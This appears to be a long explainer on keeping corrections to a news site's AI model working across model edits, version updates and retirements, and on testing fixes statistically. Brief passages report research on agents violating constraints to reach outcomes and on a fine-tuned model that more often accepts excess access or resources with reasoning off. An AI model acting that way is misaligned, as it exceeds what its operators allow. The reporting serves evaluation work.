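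Compression affects knowledge edits too. Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024), in *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, tried 417 combinations of editing, unlearning and compression. Edits generally got worse as compression increased, most steeply when quantization went from 4 bits to 2. Editing before compressing worked better with the quantization method GPTQ, but compressing first worked better with AWQ, another quantization method, and generally with pruning, which sets some weights to zero. An operator who tests an edit at full precision and then releases a compressed model hasn't tested the model people will use.

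### Reapplying edits to a new model

If the operator replaces the whole model with one that wasn't trained from the edited weights, the edit is gone. The operator can't copy the old change into the new model, because an algorithm such as ROME calculates it from the old model's matrix and key for Farrant. Even the full set of weight changes from fine-tuning transferred well only between closely related versions. The engineers need to save the correction itself and calculate a new edit.

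A useful log entry for Farrant would contain:

- her name and any other names readers use for her
- the wrong answer, the right one and the evidence for it
- the facts that follow, such as that no court sentenced her
- the facts that must stay the same, such as those about the other Farrant
- the questions the engineers used to check the edit
- the model version, editing method and settings

As with a fine-tuning patch, the engineers should first test the new model without any edits and skip the entries it already gets right. They should also check that each correction is still true, since one that names the town's mayor may be wrong after an election. Two entries may also contradict each other. *OneEdit* (2024) describes a system that resolves such conflicts before it changes the model, by comparing editing requests with a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts.

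Replaying a long log of edits in order is risky. Side effects build up, and *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?* (2026) warns that later edits can also partly overwrite earlier ones. In examples from *HiEdit* (2026) with 2,000 to 20,000 successive edits to Llama 3 8B, older methods often failed or produced broken text, especially for the earliest edits. If the log lists four successive mayors of a city, the engineers should apply only the edit for the latest one.

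The editing method may not work on the new model. Cheng and colleagues tried to edit a DeepSeek model using three choices of layers. With the layers a standard procedure selected, only 20.17% of edits succeeded when they made 1,000, and 0.4% when they made 10,000. They left the model out of their main results. An operator who switched to such a model would be unable to write the logged edits into its weights, even with a complete log.

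The alternative is to keep the corrections outside the weights permanently, as SERAC does. *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (2022) introduced this method, which uses stored corrections, a classifier and a small second model. The operator can put all three in front of the new model. Questions that the classifier misses go to the new model, which may make the old mistake or a different one. The engineers still have to check those answers, but they don't have to edit anything again.

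## What else breaks when the model is replaced by a newer version?

Replacing the model removes every fix stored in the old weights. The new model can also fail on questions that never needed a fix because the old model happened to answer them correctly. Prompts and filters that engineers adjusted to the old model can become less effective. OpenAI's goblins were easy to notice because they were new, but it is harder to notice that something has stopped working, especially when the new version is better on average.

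### Gains that hide losses

Suppose the news site has 100 stored questions. The old version of the model passes 80 of them and the new one passes 84. Question by question, the results might be:

| | New version passes | New version fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Old version fails | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Total | 84 | 16 | 100 |

The new version passes 14 questions that the old one failed and fails 10 that the old one passed, so its score rises by four points despite ten new failures. Each new failure is called a negative flip, and the negative flip rate here is 10%. The total scores don't show this rate, because they would be the same if the new version had fixed 4 failures and introduced none, or fixed 20 and introduced 16.

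Some researchers divide by the number of cases that the old version passed, which gives 10/80, or 12.5%. Sheng and Lu (2026) count this way in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*. They trace the idea to two 2021 papers, one by Sijie Yan and colleagues on image recognition and one by Yuqing Xie and colleagues on language.

An assistant can answer the same question differently each time, so some of the ten flips could be due to chance. To separate chance from real change, Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, asked three OpenAI models (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) the same 900 questions, repeating each question 50 times per model. They counted a question as reliably better or worse if its share of correct answers changed by at least 20 percentage points between models and a statistical test showed that chance was an unlikely explanation.

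| Update | Test | Average score | Reliably better | Reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 points | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Mathematics | +7.3 points | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | Following instructions | +1.9 points | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 points | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Mathematics | −4.1 points | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| | Following instructions | −3.9 points | 6.7% | 13.3% |

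Every test showed both gains and losses, and so did the direct upgrade from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol. When Xu and Wu shuffled the version labels to estimate how much change would occur by chance, the same procedure almost always found no change. But they deliberately chose tests that were moderately difficult for the models, so an ordinary set of questions would probably show fewer changes.

Asking each question once would have missed most of the losses. Across all the comparisons, Xu and Wu found 202 cases in which the answers to a question got reliably worse. Comparing one randomly chosen answer from each version showed a change from right to wrong in only 87 of them. It also showed that change in 88 cases where the answers had not reliably got worse, including eight where they had reliably improved.

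The loss in instruction following was mostly a matter of format. Under strict scoring, GPT-5.6 Sol did 3.9 points worse than GPT-5.5, but when Xu and Wu ignored surface formatting, the gap shrank to 0.04 points. Someone reading the answers might not notice the difference, but it would affect software that expects an exact format. For example, if a new model puts surnames in bold, the raw text may be `Odile **Farrant**`, and a filter that searches for "Odile Farrant" will miss it.

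### Requirements that nobody wrote down

An operator's prompt states only some of what the operator wants and leaves the rest to the model's default behaviour. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested how well such defaults persist when the model is updated. They collected 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, advising travellers and writing product descriptions. Each prompt stated 10 of the requirements for its task and left out the other 10. They then compared the May, August and November 2024 versions of GPT-4o, and versions 3, 3.1 and 3.3 of Meta's Llama with 70 billion weights.

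Most requirements held steady or improved from one version to another, but 22.9% of cases got worse. Among requirements that the prompt did not mention, 5.9% fell by more than 20%, almost twice the share among stated ones. The August version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to write text that readers could skim, although both had the same product name.

This matters for fixes because a correct answer can come from the model's default behavior. If the news site's new model already describes Farrant as a witness, the engineers have good reason not to reapply the old patch. But then no fix is keeping the answer correct, and the version after that may accuse her again, so they should keep testing each new version with the questions about her.

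Deleting a line from a prompt carries a similar risk. Yang and colleagues found that models met 65.2% of the requirements taken from existing developers' prompts even when the prompt left them out. Someone who deletes such a requirement to shorten the prompt will probably see no change, but the model may stop meeting it after the next update, when nobody connects the failure with the deletion.

Stating every requirement also causes problems, because each extra instruction makes a model less likely to follow the others. Yang and colleagues recommend testing every requirement but stating only those that the current model needs. An operator might reasonably keep a line that prevents a false accusation even if the current model doesn't need it, since one more line has little effect on the others and a false accusation could do serious harm.

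Operators may also rely on a model to refuse certain requests without writing that down. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), newer GPT and Claude models refused substantially less often by default than their predecessors, while a newer Qwen model refused more often. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compared nine pairs of older and newer models on the same 40 scenarios. The newer model misbehaved less often in five pairs and more often in four.

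Other evidence suggests more stability. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that refusals differed less between generations of the same family than between families. But its comparison across generations covered few models, and here too a newer model could refuse as often overall as the old one while answering a request that the old one refused.

### Can a team test only the risky questions?

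Testing would take less work if engineers could predict which answers an update will break. Sheng and Lu looked for signals that engineers could use to predict this. They studied updates to open models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, mostly with 7 to 9 billion weights, on multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming.

Some of the signals, such as the new model's confidence in its answer, use only one version. Others compare the two versions, for example by measuring how much less probability the old model assigns to the new model's answer, or how far apart the two models' internal vectors are for the same text. Sheng and Lu scored each signal by how often it ranked a randomly chosen negative flip above a randomly chosen answer that had stayed correct, so guessing would score 0.5.

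On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, the new model's confidence scored 0.82 to 0.85, and other signals rarely did better. On harder mathematics and on programming, comparing the two versions often helped, but the most useful comparison varied between updates. Combining signals rarely beat the best single one.

Sheng and Lu suggest that this depends on the form of the answer. A multiple-choice answer is a single choice, so the model's confidence in that choice captures most of the risk. A program can look fluent and still fail because of one wrong line. They did not test this hypothesis separately.

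Testing only the questions on which the old model had low confidence isn't reliable either. Low confidence predicted flips fairly well on MMLU-Pro, with scores of 0.74 to 0.84, but on HumanEval, a programming test, the scores ranged from 0.44 to 0.64.

The signals are also weaker on live questions, where nobody knows whether the old answer was right. In that setting, the score for the new model's confidence on MMLU-Pro fell to between 0.59 and 0.63, probably because the new model also has low confidence on questions that both versions get wrong.

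Sheng and Lu tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model. Their most successful example was an update of Gemma tested on programming, where this caught 5 of 17 negative flips and raised the overall score by 1.8 points, or about three problems. In two other examples it brought no clear gain, because it also lost correct answers from the new model. They also chose the signals used to rank risk after seeing the results, which an operator can't do.

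So a team shouldn't use these signals to skip stored questions. The news site can run all its questions about Farrant after an update, and it already knows the correct answers. The signals are more useful for deciding which of thousands of unchecked answers a person should read first, but even that requires access to the model's internal numbers.

### What updates broke in practice

Tursio sells a search tool that turns questions about business data into database operations. In *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025), its staff report running the same prompts on newer OpenAI models. Every test passed on GPT-4-32k, the model they had built the tool for, but 98% passed on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview.

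Both newer models used column names that didn't exist in the database. GPT-4.1 no longer sorted results by date when a user asked for a trend "over time", because it followed instructions more literally and the prompt had never mentioned sorting. GPT-4.5-preview added messages that Tursio's software couldn't read. After the engineers rewrote the prompts with explicit rules and examples, GPT-4.1 passed every test.

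This is a company's account of its own product, and it doesn't include the number of tests in the suite. Because the old model passed every test, the suite can't show any gains, so the newer models may have improved on questions outside it. Still, at a 2% failure rate, a tool that answers thousands of questions a day could give many wrong answers.

A behaviour lost in one version can also return in a later one. In *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (Jacopin, 2026), models had to write a program from a prompt that included doctests, which are short examples of how to use a program, with the expected results. Claude Haiku 3 kept all the doctests in its program, Haiku 3.5 removed them all, and Haiku 4.5 kept them all again.

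Claude Opus behaved similarly with tests in Rust, another programming language. Opus 4, 4.1 and 4.5 left out all 28 tests, but Opus 4.6 kept them. The programs from the three older versions worked, so a team that checked only whether the code worked would have missed both the loss of the tests and their return.

These results all come from one programming task, and Jacopin ran some of the Opus versions only once. Opus 4.5 also kept comparable tests in Python, so the behavior seems to depend on the language. Even so, the Haiku results show why one successful update is weak evidence about the next. A team that saw the doctests return in 4.5 might delete its instruction to keep them, and a later version could drop them again.

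*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) reports much larger losses. The researchers had successive versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama grade how well a passage answers a search query, on a scale from 0 to 3. They kept the prompts the same and compared the grades with people's. With a simple prompt, 2.3% of judgements went from right to wrong when Gemini 3.8 Flash replaced 3.7 Flash, and 28.0% did when GPT-5 Mini replaced GPT-4o Mini.

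The paper's text describes these figures as shares of the judgements that the older model got right, but they must be shares of all judgements. GPT-4o Mini got about 58% right, so losing 28% of those would lower the score by at most about 16 points, but it fell by about 21. GPT-5 Mini therefore got wrong nearly half of the judgements that GPT-4o Mini had got right.

With a more detailed prompt, which broke each judgement into several questions, the same change of model turned only 11.5% of judgements from right to wrong, and the overall score rose. But the change from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash turned more judgements from right to wrong with the detailed prompt (11.5%) than with the simple one (4.8%). An operator can't assume that a prompt that limits losses in one update will do so in another.

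Yu and colleagues counted any difference from the human grade as an error, so a change from 2 to 3 could count as a regression even though people might disagree about it. The figures also matter for testing, because teams often use one model to grade another's answers. If the grading model changes, an unchanged assistant can appear better or worse.

### Training new versions to lose less

Developers can train a new version to keep more of the old one's correct answers. One method, distillation, rewards the new model for matching the old model's output as well as for giving the right answer. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) explains that the 2021 work on language set a limit, possibly zero, on the negative flip rate and then approximated that limit with a distillation term. Other methods choose between the two models' answers or combine them, which requires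 running both models.

*RAGFlip* (2026) describes another approach, which Schumann and colleagues proposed in 2024. It mixes the weights of the two versions:

mixed weights = (1 − α) × old weights + α × new weights.

An α of 0 gives the old model, and an α of 1 gives the new one. A value in between may keep most of the new model's gains while losing fewer of the old model's answers. Like copying a patch, this requires two models with the same structure.

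*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) reports fewer flips at equal or better accuracy, but only for image classification, where the developer knows every category in advance. An assistant can receive any question. A developer that limits flips on its own test questions also has no reason to include a question about Farrant. The news site could share its questions with the developer, but the site would still have to run its own check of the new model.

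### Staying on a fixed version

An operator can delay an update by requesting a specific dated version of a model instead of the latest one. This keeps the weights the same, which preserves fine-tuning patches, default behaviour and the fit between the prompt and the model. Jacopin recommends this approach for automated programming tools.

Keeping the model version fixed does not protect against changes around the model, such as a refreshed index or an edited prompt. The provider can also change how the operator's software communicates with the model. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the version of its developer interface dated 21 October 2026 rejects any request that sets the temperature. OpenAI scheduled its services for storing prompts and running test suites to end on 30 November 2026, so an operator that kept its regression tests there had to move them.

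Nor does a fixed version last forever, unless the operator runs an open model on its own machines. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) describes a company that has had to replace the models behind its products roughly every 12 months. As of late 2026, the two providers make these promises:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum notice | Six months for generally available models, three for specialised variants, possibly two weeks for previews | 60 days for publicly released models |
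| Exceptions | Safety or compliance concerns | Some partners' cloud platforms set their own dates |
| Earliest date for current models | None listed before an announcement | Listed, such as 9 November 2027 for Claude Fable 5.2 |
| After retirement | Dedicated capacity in some cases | Keeps the weights and hopes to make old models available again |

These promises cover only timing. Both companies recommend a replacement and advise customers to test it, but neither promises that it will answer as the old model did. In one thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user asks the company to keep GPT-4.1 until there is a "Genuine Behavioral Replacement".

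The notice can also be shorter than expected. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 from its developer interface on 14 January 2027, giving three months' notice instead of six. The policy allows exceptions, but OpenAI gave no reason in its list entry for the announcement. The recommended replacement is GPT-6 Luna, so operators who stayed on GPT-4.1 must skip several generations.

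Retiring a model disrupts fine-tuned fixes the most. OpenAI shuts down a fine-tuned model together with the model it is based on, and from 6 January 2027 even existing customers can't start new training jobs on its self-service platform. An operator that fixed GPT-4.1 by fine-tuning will lose the fix on 14 January, when that model shuts down, and won't be able to train GPT-6 Luna there to replace it. The operator will have to move the correction into a prompt, a filter or the retrieval index, or find another provider.

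A company can also remove a model from its chat app and its developer interface at different times. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from most of ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 but made no change to the developer interface at that time (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI reports that it removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March, but that developers can use the model until April 2027. Between the two removals, the same question can go to different models depending on where the user asks it.

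Many developers replace a retired model only after it has been shut down. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, studied code changes that replaced retired OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models in public GitHub projects. An estimated 82% of the replacements came after the shutdown date. Reviewers classed 40% of a sample of these late changes as repairs to a live product. Not all of the projects had broken, since some were no longer in active use.

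Longer notice seems to help. Developers made 89% of the replacements late when Anthropic gave 60 to 114 days' notice, but only 13% when OpenAI gave a year's notice for a service called the Assistants API. Replacing that service required more rewriting than changing a model name, which may also have encouraged developers to plan ahead.

Some failures went unnoticed because the software hid the error. One project's tool for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time once its model was no longer available. Only 4.5% of the messages describing the changes mentioned a test suite, though some teams may have run tests without saying so. Kim concludes that most developers switched models without measuring what the new one did worse.

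## What test would show that a fix works?

A team can find out what a fix changes by asking the assistant the same stored questions before and after the fix. The result depends on which questions the team asks, which parts of the assistant are switched on, how many answers the team collects and who grades them. The news site's engineers have to decide these things before they can tell Odile Farrant that the assistant no longer accuses her.

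### A test set for one false claim

The set starts with the question that failed, "Who is Odile Farrant?" Before repairing anything, the engineers should ask it repeatedly until they have seen the accusation themselves. If the assistant accuses her in 30 of 100 answers before the fix and in none of 100 afterwards, its behaviour has changed. If it accused her in only 1% of answers before the fix, ten clean answers afterwards are weak evidence that the fix worked, because an unrepaired assistant would give the same result about 90% of the time. Seeing the failure first also lets the engineers confirm that their grading method detects it.

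The other questions look for ways in which the accusation could survive, and for damage that the fix could do.

| Group | Cases | Example | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original question | 1 | "Who is Odile Farrant?" | The fix doesn't work, or a later change undid it |
| Rewordings | 49 | "Did that surveyor Farrant do time?" | The fix recognises only certain words |
| Other languages | 30 | The same questions in Polish | The filter or the training examples cover only English |
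| Longer conversations | 20 | The reader repeats the rumour, discusses the trial for ten messages, then asks about her | The context revives the old answer or weakens an instruction |
| Implied facts | 30 | "Which local surveyors have been to prison?" | The fix changed one statement but not what follows from it |
| Neighbouring questions | 70 | "What sentence did the defendant receive?" | The fix blocks or alters correct answers |

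Commey recommends 50 to 200 cases for a set small enough to run after every change, so these 200 are at the upper limit. The engineers should run the set on each surface. If a question fails only in the phone app, the fix probably doesn't reach the app. The voice service needs spoken questions, because speech recognition might transcribe "Farrant" as "Ferrant", and a filter that looks for her name might then miss it.

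The engineers need to mark each response about Farrant as correct, an accusation or no answer. If they counted every response without an accusation as a pass, an assistant that crashed whenever her name came up would score 100%.

### Why so many neighbouring questions?

The neighbouring questions cover the other Farrant, the real defendant, other witnesses and ordinary archive searches. They make up a third of the set because a change that fixes one task can make another worse. Commey's study of generic prompt improvements, which first appeared in January 2026, measured this effect.

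He gave two small open models three kinds of task, with 30 tests of each. The models had to extract data in a strict format, answer from supplied documents with citations, or follow instructions such as writing a set number of bullet points. He then either added generic rules to the user's prompt or used a full "improved" system prompt.

| Task | Model | Original prompt | Generic rules added | Improved system prompt |
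|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting data | Llama 3 8B | 0 | 2 | 28 |
| | Qwen 2.5 7B | 4 | 22 | 30 |
| Answering from documents | Llama 3 8B | 19 | 22 | 16 |
| | Qwen 2.5 7B | 26 | 9 | 16 |
| Following instructions | Llama 3 8B | 20 | 20 | 24 |
| | Qwen 2.5 7B | 20 | 17 | 19 |

The rules that raised Qwen's extraction score from 4 to 22 also cut its document score from 26 to 9. A team that tested only extraction would have judged them a success and released them. Testing on Llama would not have revealed the damage either, because Llama's document score rose slightly. Commey also tried guidance worded to avoid any conflict with the tasks, but the document scores still fell, to 21 for Qwen and 16 for Llama.

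The document tests checked for citation marks and expected words, so some of the answers that stopped passing may have been correct but in the wrong format. Those answers would still break an operator's software if it depends on that format.

### Questions that the developers don't see

Engineers who can read a failing question may fix the assistant's answer to that question only. They might add "did time" to the filter because it appears in the test set, but miss "served eighteen months". Someone outside the repair team should therefore write some of the cases, perhaps 60 of the 200, and hide them from the engineers, who would learn only how many pass in each group.

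If 97% of the open cases pass but only 70% of the hidden ones do, the engineers have probably fitted the fix to the cases they could see. In Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, training on dilemmas like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of a wider audit. Once an engineer reads a hidden case to find out why it failed, it belongs in the open set, and whoever maintains the hidden set has to write a new case to replace it.

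The US standards agency NIST applies the same principle to whole models. In July 2026 it announced a programme that tests models on data their developers can't access, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. This prevents test questions from ending up in the training data and inflating the scores.

### Testing one layer at a time

A test of the full system shows what readers will see. To find out why the accusation no longer appears, the engineers have to repeat the test on a copy that readers can't reach, with parts of the system switched off.

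| Full system | Filter off | Filter and retrieval off | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Fail | Fail | The filter hides an accusation that the model can make without any document |
| Pass | Fail | Pass | The filter hides an accusation that comes from a document in the index |
| Pass | Pass | Fail | Documents correct a model that would otherwise accuse her |
| Pass | Pass | Pass | Neither the model nor the documents produce the accusation in this test |

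The fixes in the first three rows only suppress the accusation, and the table shows which change could bring it back. The third fix, for example, works only as long as the search keeps finding a good page about Farrant.

Real results are usually mixed. Suppose the full system makes no accusations when asked the 130 questions about Farrant, but makes one in 41 of its answers with the filter off, and in 6 with retrieval off as well. Most of the accusations would then be coming from documents, so the engineers should look for the blog post or a copy of it. But the model still makes some accusations on its own, so they will still need the filter after they clean the index.

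The result in the fourth row could mean that the fix removed the accusation from the model, but a line in the system prompt or a fine-tuning patch could produce the same result by suppressing it. The engineers can take out the line and ask again. If the accusation returns, the line was suppressing it. Suppression inside the weights is harder to rule out, since material that had apparently been removed from a model has come back after compression or unrelated training. The engineers can at least mention the rumour in the question and test the compressed version if they plan to release one.

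Comparing the layers also helps with neighbouring questions. If the assistant can name the defendant's sentence with the filter off but not with the full system running, the filter is blocking a true answer.

An operator that rents its model from a provider can switch off its own filter but usually not the provider's. A fix that passes a test with the operator's filter off may therefore still depend on the provider's filter, which the operator can't see.

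Many models can reason in writing before they answer, so a fix should be tested with reasoning on and with it off. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 6,000 medical answers, 75% of them subtly harmful. Kaplan then asked it unrelated questions, such as whether it would accept more access or resources than a task required. With reasoning on, it gave the acceptable answer 1.2 percentage points less often than a copy trained entirely on correct advice, a difference well within chance. With reasoning off, the gap was 30.4 points. On new medical questions, the model gave harmful answers 2% of the time with reasoning on and 42% with it off.

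Kaplan created a fault rather than repairing one, and used small models. But an operator could easily make the equivalent mistake by testing a fix with reasoning on and then turning reasoning off to save money.

### How many clean answers are enough?

Suppose that the repaired assistant still accuses Farrant with some probability p each time a reader asks about her. The chance that n independent answers are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

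(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

If the true rate were above that limit, a completely clean test would happen less than 5% of the time.

| Independent answers, no failures | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

The true failure rate may be far below the limit, or zero, but the test can't show that. One failure in 300 answers raises the limit to about 1.6%.

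The more often a question comes up, the lower the limit should be. If readers ask about Farrant twenty times a month, a failure rate of 1% means one accusation every five months. But if any user might trigger the fault and the assistant gets a million questions a day, even a rate of 1 in 10,000 means 100 bad answers daily.

### Ten prompts asked thirty times

The 3/n rule requires independent trials. The engineers could collect 300 answers quickly by asking ten questions 30 times each, but those answers would not be 300 independent trials.

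In the extreme case, each question either always draws the accusation or never does. Repeating a question then adds nothing, so the engineers have tested ten questions. Ten clean results leave an upper limit of 26%, not 1%. Between the extremes, statisticians estimate how many independent answers a sample is worth:

effective sample = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ).

Here m is the number of answers per question, and ρ measures how alike the answers to one question are. It is 0 when they are no more alike than answers to different questions, and 1 when their results are identical. With 300 answers, 30 per question and ρ = 0.5, the effective sample is 300 / 15.5, or about 19, and the upper limit is about 14%. If all 300 answers are clean, the data contain no information about ρ, so the cautious choice is to use an effective sample of ten, one for each question.

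The wording of a question can greatly change how often a model fails. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had a model reword harmful requests without trying to trick the models under test. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, they estimated Qwen 2.5 7B's chance of giving a harmful answer at about 1 in 5,000 for the original wording and 45% for the worst of 25 rewordings. Repeating the original request thousands of times would not have revealed the risk from that rewording.

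*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for the standard error, the usual measure of a result's uncertainty, when test questions come in related groups. The software library *evalci* (2026) applies these formulas to repeated samples, because treating them as independent makes the error look too small. Kaplan avoided the problem by writing 30 questions with six rewordings each and treating the sample size as 30, not 180. With reasoning on, his test could reliably detect a change of about 3 percentage points. With reasoning off, the model's answers varied more, and the smallest change the test could reliably detect was 6.5 points or more. Detecting changes half as large would take four times as many questions.

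Even 300 different questions support a claim only about questions of that kind. According to ExecutiveGov, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST, 2026) distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. If the engineers wrote all 300 questions themselves, they have measured accuracy on that fixed set. To estimate accuracy on the wider population, they need questions that resemble what readers type, preferably taken from the site's logs.

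### Comparing the versions case by case

After a change, the engineers also want to know whether the assistant has improved overall. Suppose it passes 170 of the 200 cases before the fix and 180 after it, a gain of five percentage points. If the two scores came from separate sets of questions, the difference would have a standard error of 3.3 points, so chance could easily explain it.

But both versions answered the same questions, so the engineers can compare them case by case. The fix repaired 14 cases, broke 4, and left the other 182 unchanged. The standard error of the paired difference is only 2.1 points, because questions that are difficult for both versions no longer add noise.

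McNemar's test uses only the 18 cases that changed. If the fix had no overall effect, each of them would be as likely to change in one direction as in the other, like 18 tosses of a fair coin. The chance of 4 or fewer heads is 4,048 / 262,144, or 1.5%. Doubling it to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction gives

p = 2 × 0.0154 ≈ 0.03.

The improvement is therefore unlikely to be due to chance. If the fix had repaired 14 cases and broken 10, p would be 0.54, and the engineers would have no good evidence of an overall improvement.

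A low p-value doesn't make the four broken cases acceptable. Some may have failed by chance, so the engineers should first ask those four questions again, perhaps 50 times each with both versions. If the fix does cause a new accusation against the other Farrant, they should hold it back whatever the total.

The test can also confirm damage. Qwen went from passing 26 of Commey's 30 document cases to passing 9, so at least 17 broke. Even if all four cases it had failed started to pass, and 21 therefore broke, p would be below 0.001. The result is somewhat less certain than that, because Commey made half of the cases from templates and the cases may not be fully independent.

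It also helps to run the set twice on the same version before comparing versions. Kaplan did this for each of his 40 model setups. On questions about self-interest, the two runs typically differed by about 3 points even though nothing had changed. If the news site's two runs differ by that much, a 3-point gain after a fix could be chance variation.

### Estimating rare failures from few samples

Some serious faults are too rare to find with a few hundred questions. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models. One of them, Llama 3.1 8B, complied with 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, always choosing the most likely next word. When it answered each request 10,000 times with some randomness in its word choice, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

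That second figure depends heavily on the grader, which was another model. If a grader wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests that got only safe answers would still have at least one flagged after 10,000 tries. The true figure could therefore be well below 74%, although repeated sampling surely found many failures that single answers missed.

Collecting 10,000 answers per question is expensive, so Angell and colleagues used a shortcut called importance sampling. They altered the model's internal signals to make harmful answers common, sampled from this altered version, and corrected for the alteration. For each bad answer, the correction is

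weight = probability under the real model / probability under the altered model.

The estimated failure rate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of samples. If 250 of 500 answers from the altered model accuse Farrant, and each was 5,000 times less likely under the real model, each counts as 1/5,000. The estimate is then 250/500 × 1/5,000, or 1 in 10,000. Ordinary sampling would need about 30,000 answers, none accusing Farrant, to put an upper limit of 1 in 10,000 on the rate. In the paper's tests, the shortcut matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It requires access to the model's weights, and the paper did not test it on models that reason before answering.

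Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure the probability of a bad answer to each test question and use the highest values to estimate the highest probability among many questions that nobody has asked yet. Each time the number of questions grows tenfold, the logarithm of the highest probability tends to shrink by the same factor. For example, if the worst of 100 questions gets a bad answer 0.1% of the time and the worst of 1,000 gets one 1% of the time, the base-10 logarithms are −3 and −2, so the factor is two-thirds. Multiplying by two-thirds again gives −1.33 for 10,000 questions, or about 5%, and doing so once more gives −0.89 for 100,000, or about 13%.

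When 900 questions were used to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is accurate enough to warn an operator that failures will appear in wider use even if the test found none, but not to certify how often they will occur. The forecast relies on the ten highest values in the test, so a few unusual questions can distort it. It also assumes that users will ask the same kinds of questions as the testers did.

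### Grading by rule, by person and by model

All of these calculations depend on the answers being graded correctly. Grading with a rule is the fastest method. It suits narrow properties, such as whether an answer contains Farrant's name, but a rule that searches for fixed words makes the same mistakes as an exact-string filter.

Small changes to a scoring rule can also reverse a result. In Commey's original run, Llama 3 passed all 20 extraction tests with the basic prompt and 18 with the improved one. In the later run, which included those 20 tests, it passed none of 30 with the basic prompt and 28 with the improved one. The result probably reversed because the later rule rejected any answer with extra text around the data.

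People can judge meaning, and the engineers need human labels to check any other grader. But one person reading 30,000 answers at ten seconds each would need 83 hours, so teams often have a language model grade the answers, using a question such as "Does this answer state or imply that Odile Farrant committed a crime?"

Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten models grade 600 answers to difficult exam questions. The models also received the correct answers, and their grades were right 96.5% of the time on average. This figure is probably slightly too high, because Vaugrante and Hagendorff treated the majority verdict as the truth wherever at least 90% of the grading setups agreed, and resolved only the other 47 cases by hand.

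The kind of mistake graders made varied much more than their accuracy. Vaugrante and Hagendorff measured leniency, the share of a grader's errors in which it passed a wrong answer. Switching the grading model changed leniency by up to 56.1 percentage points, and more detailed instructions reduced it by 28.9. Two graders with the same accuracy can therefore rate the same assistant differently.

High agreement with people can be misleading too, especially when failures are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 answers accuse Farrant, and a grader catches 10 of them but wrongly flags 10 clean answers. It agrees with the human labels 98% of the time, but so would a grader that passed everything. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, is only 0.49 for the first grader and zero for the second. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared 21 grading models over 541,000 judgments and found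 that raw agreement was 33 to 41 points higher than chance-corrected agreement for every model.

A grader's errors can also make a low failure rate impossible to confirm. If f is the true failure rate, c the share of bad answers the grader catches and w the share of good answers it wrongly flags, then

reported rate = f × c + (1 − f) × w.

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, estimate c and w from a small set of human-labelled answers, then calculate the highest flag rate at which an assistant passes. Suppose the news site wants to show that f is below 1%, and its grader has c = 95% and w = 2%. If f were exactly 1%, the grader would flag 2.93% of answers. With 10,000 graded answers, and c and w estimated from 100 bad and 900 good ones, the method allows for uncertainty by lowering the maximum flag rate to about 2.1%. The grader would flag 2% of a perfect assistant's answers,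 so only a nearly perfect assistant could pass.

It would be simpler for a person to read the 200 to 300 flagged answers and discard the false alarms. To find out how many accusations the grader misses, someone would still have to read a sample of the answers it passed.

### When the grader changes

A team that replaces its grading model between two tests may see a regression that didn't happen, or miss one that did. The formula shows how, again with invented numbers:

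| | True failure rate | Bad answers caught | Good answers wrongly flagged | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2% | 90% | 1% | 2.8% |
| Same assistant, stricter grader | 2% | 95% | 4% | 5.8% |
| Worse assistant, more lenient grader | 5% | 50% | 0.2% | 2.7% |

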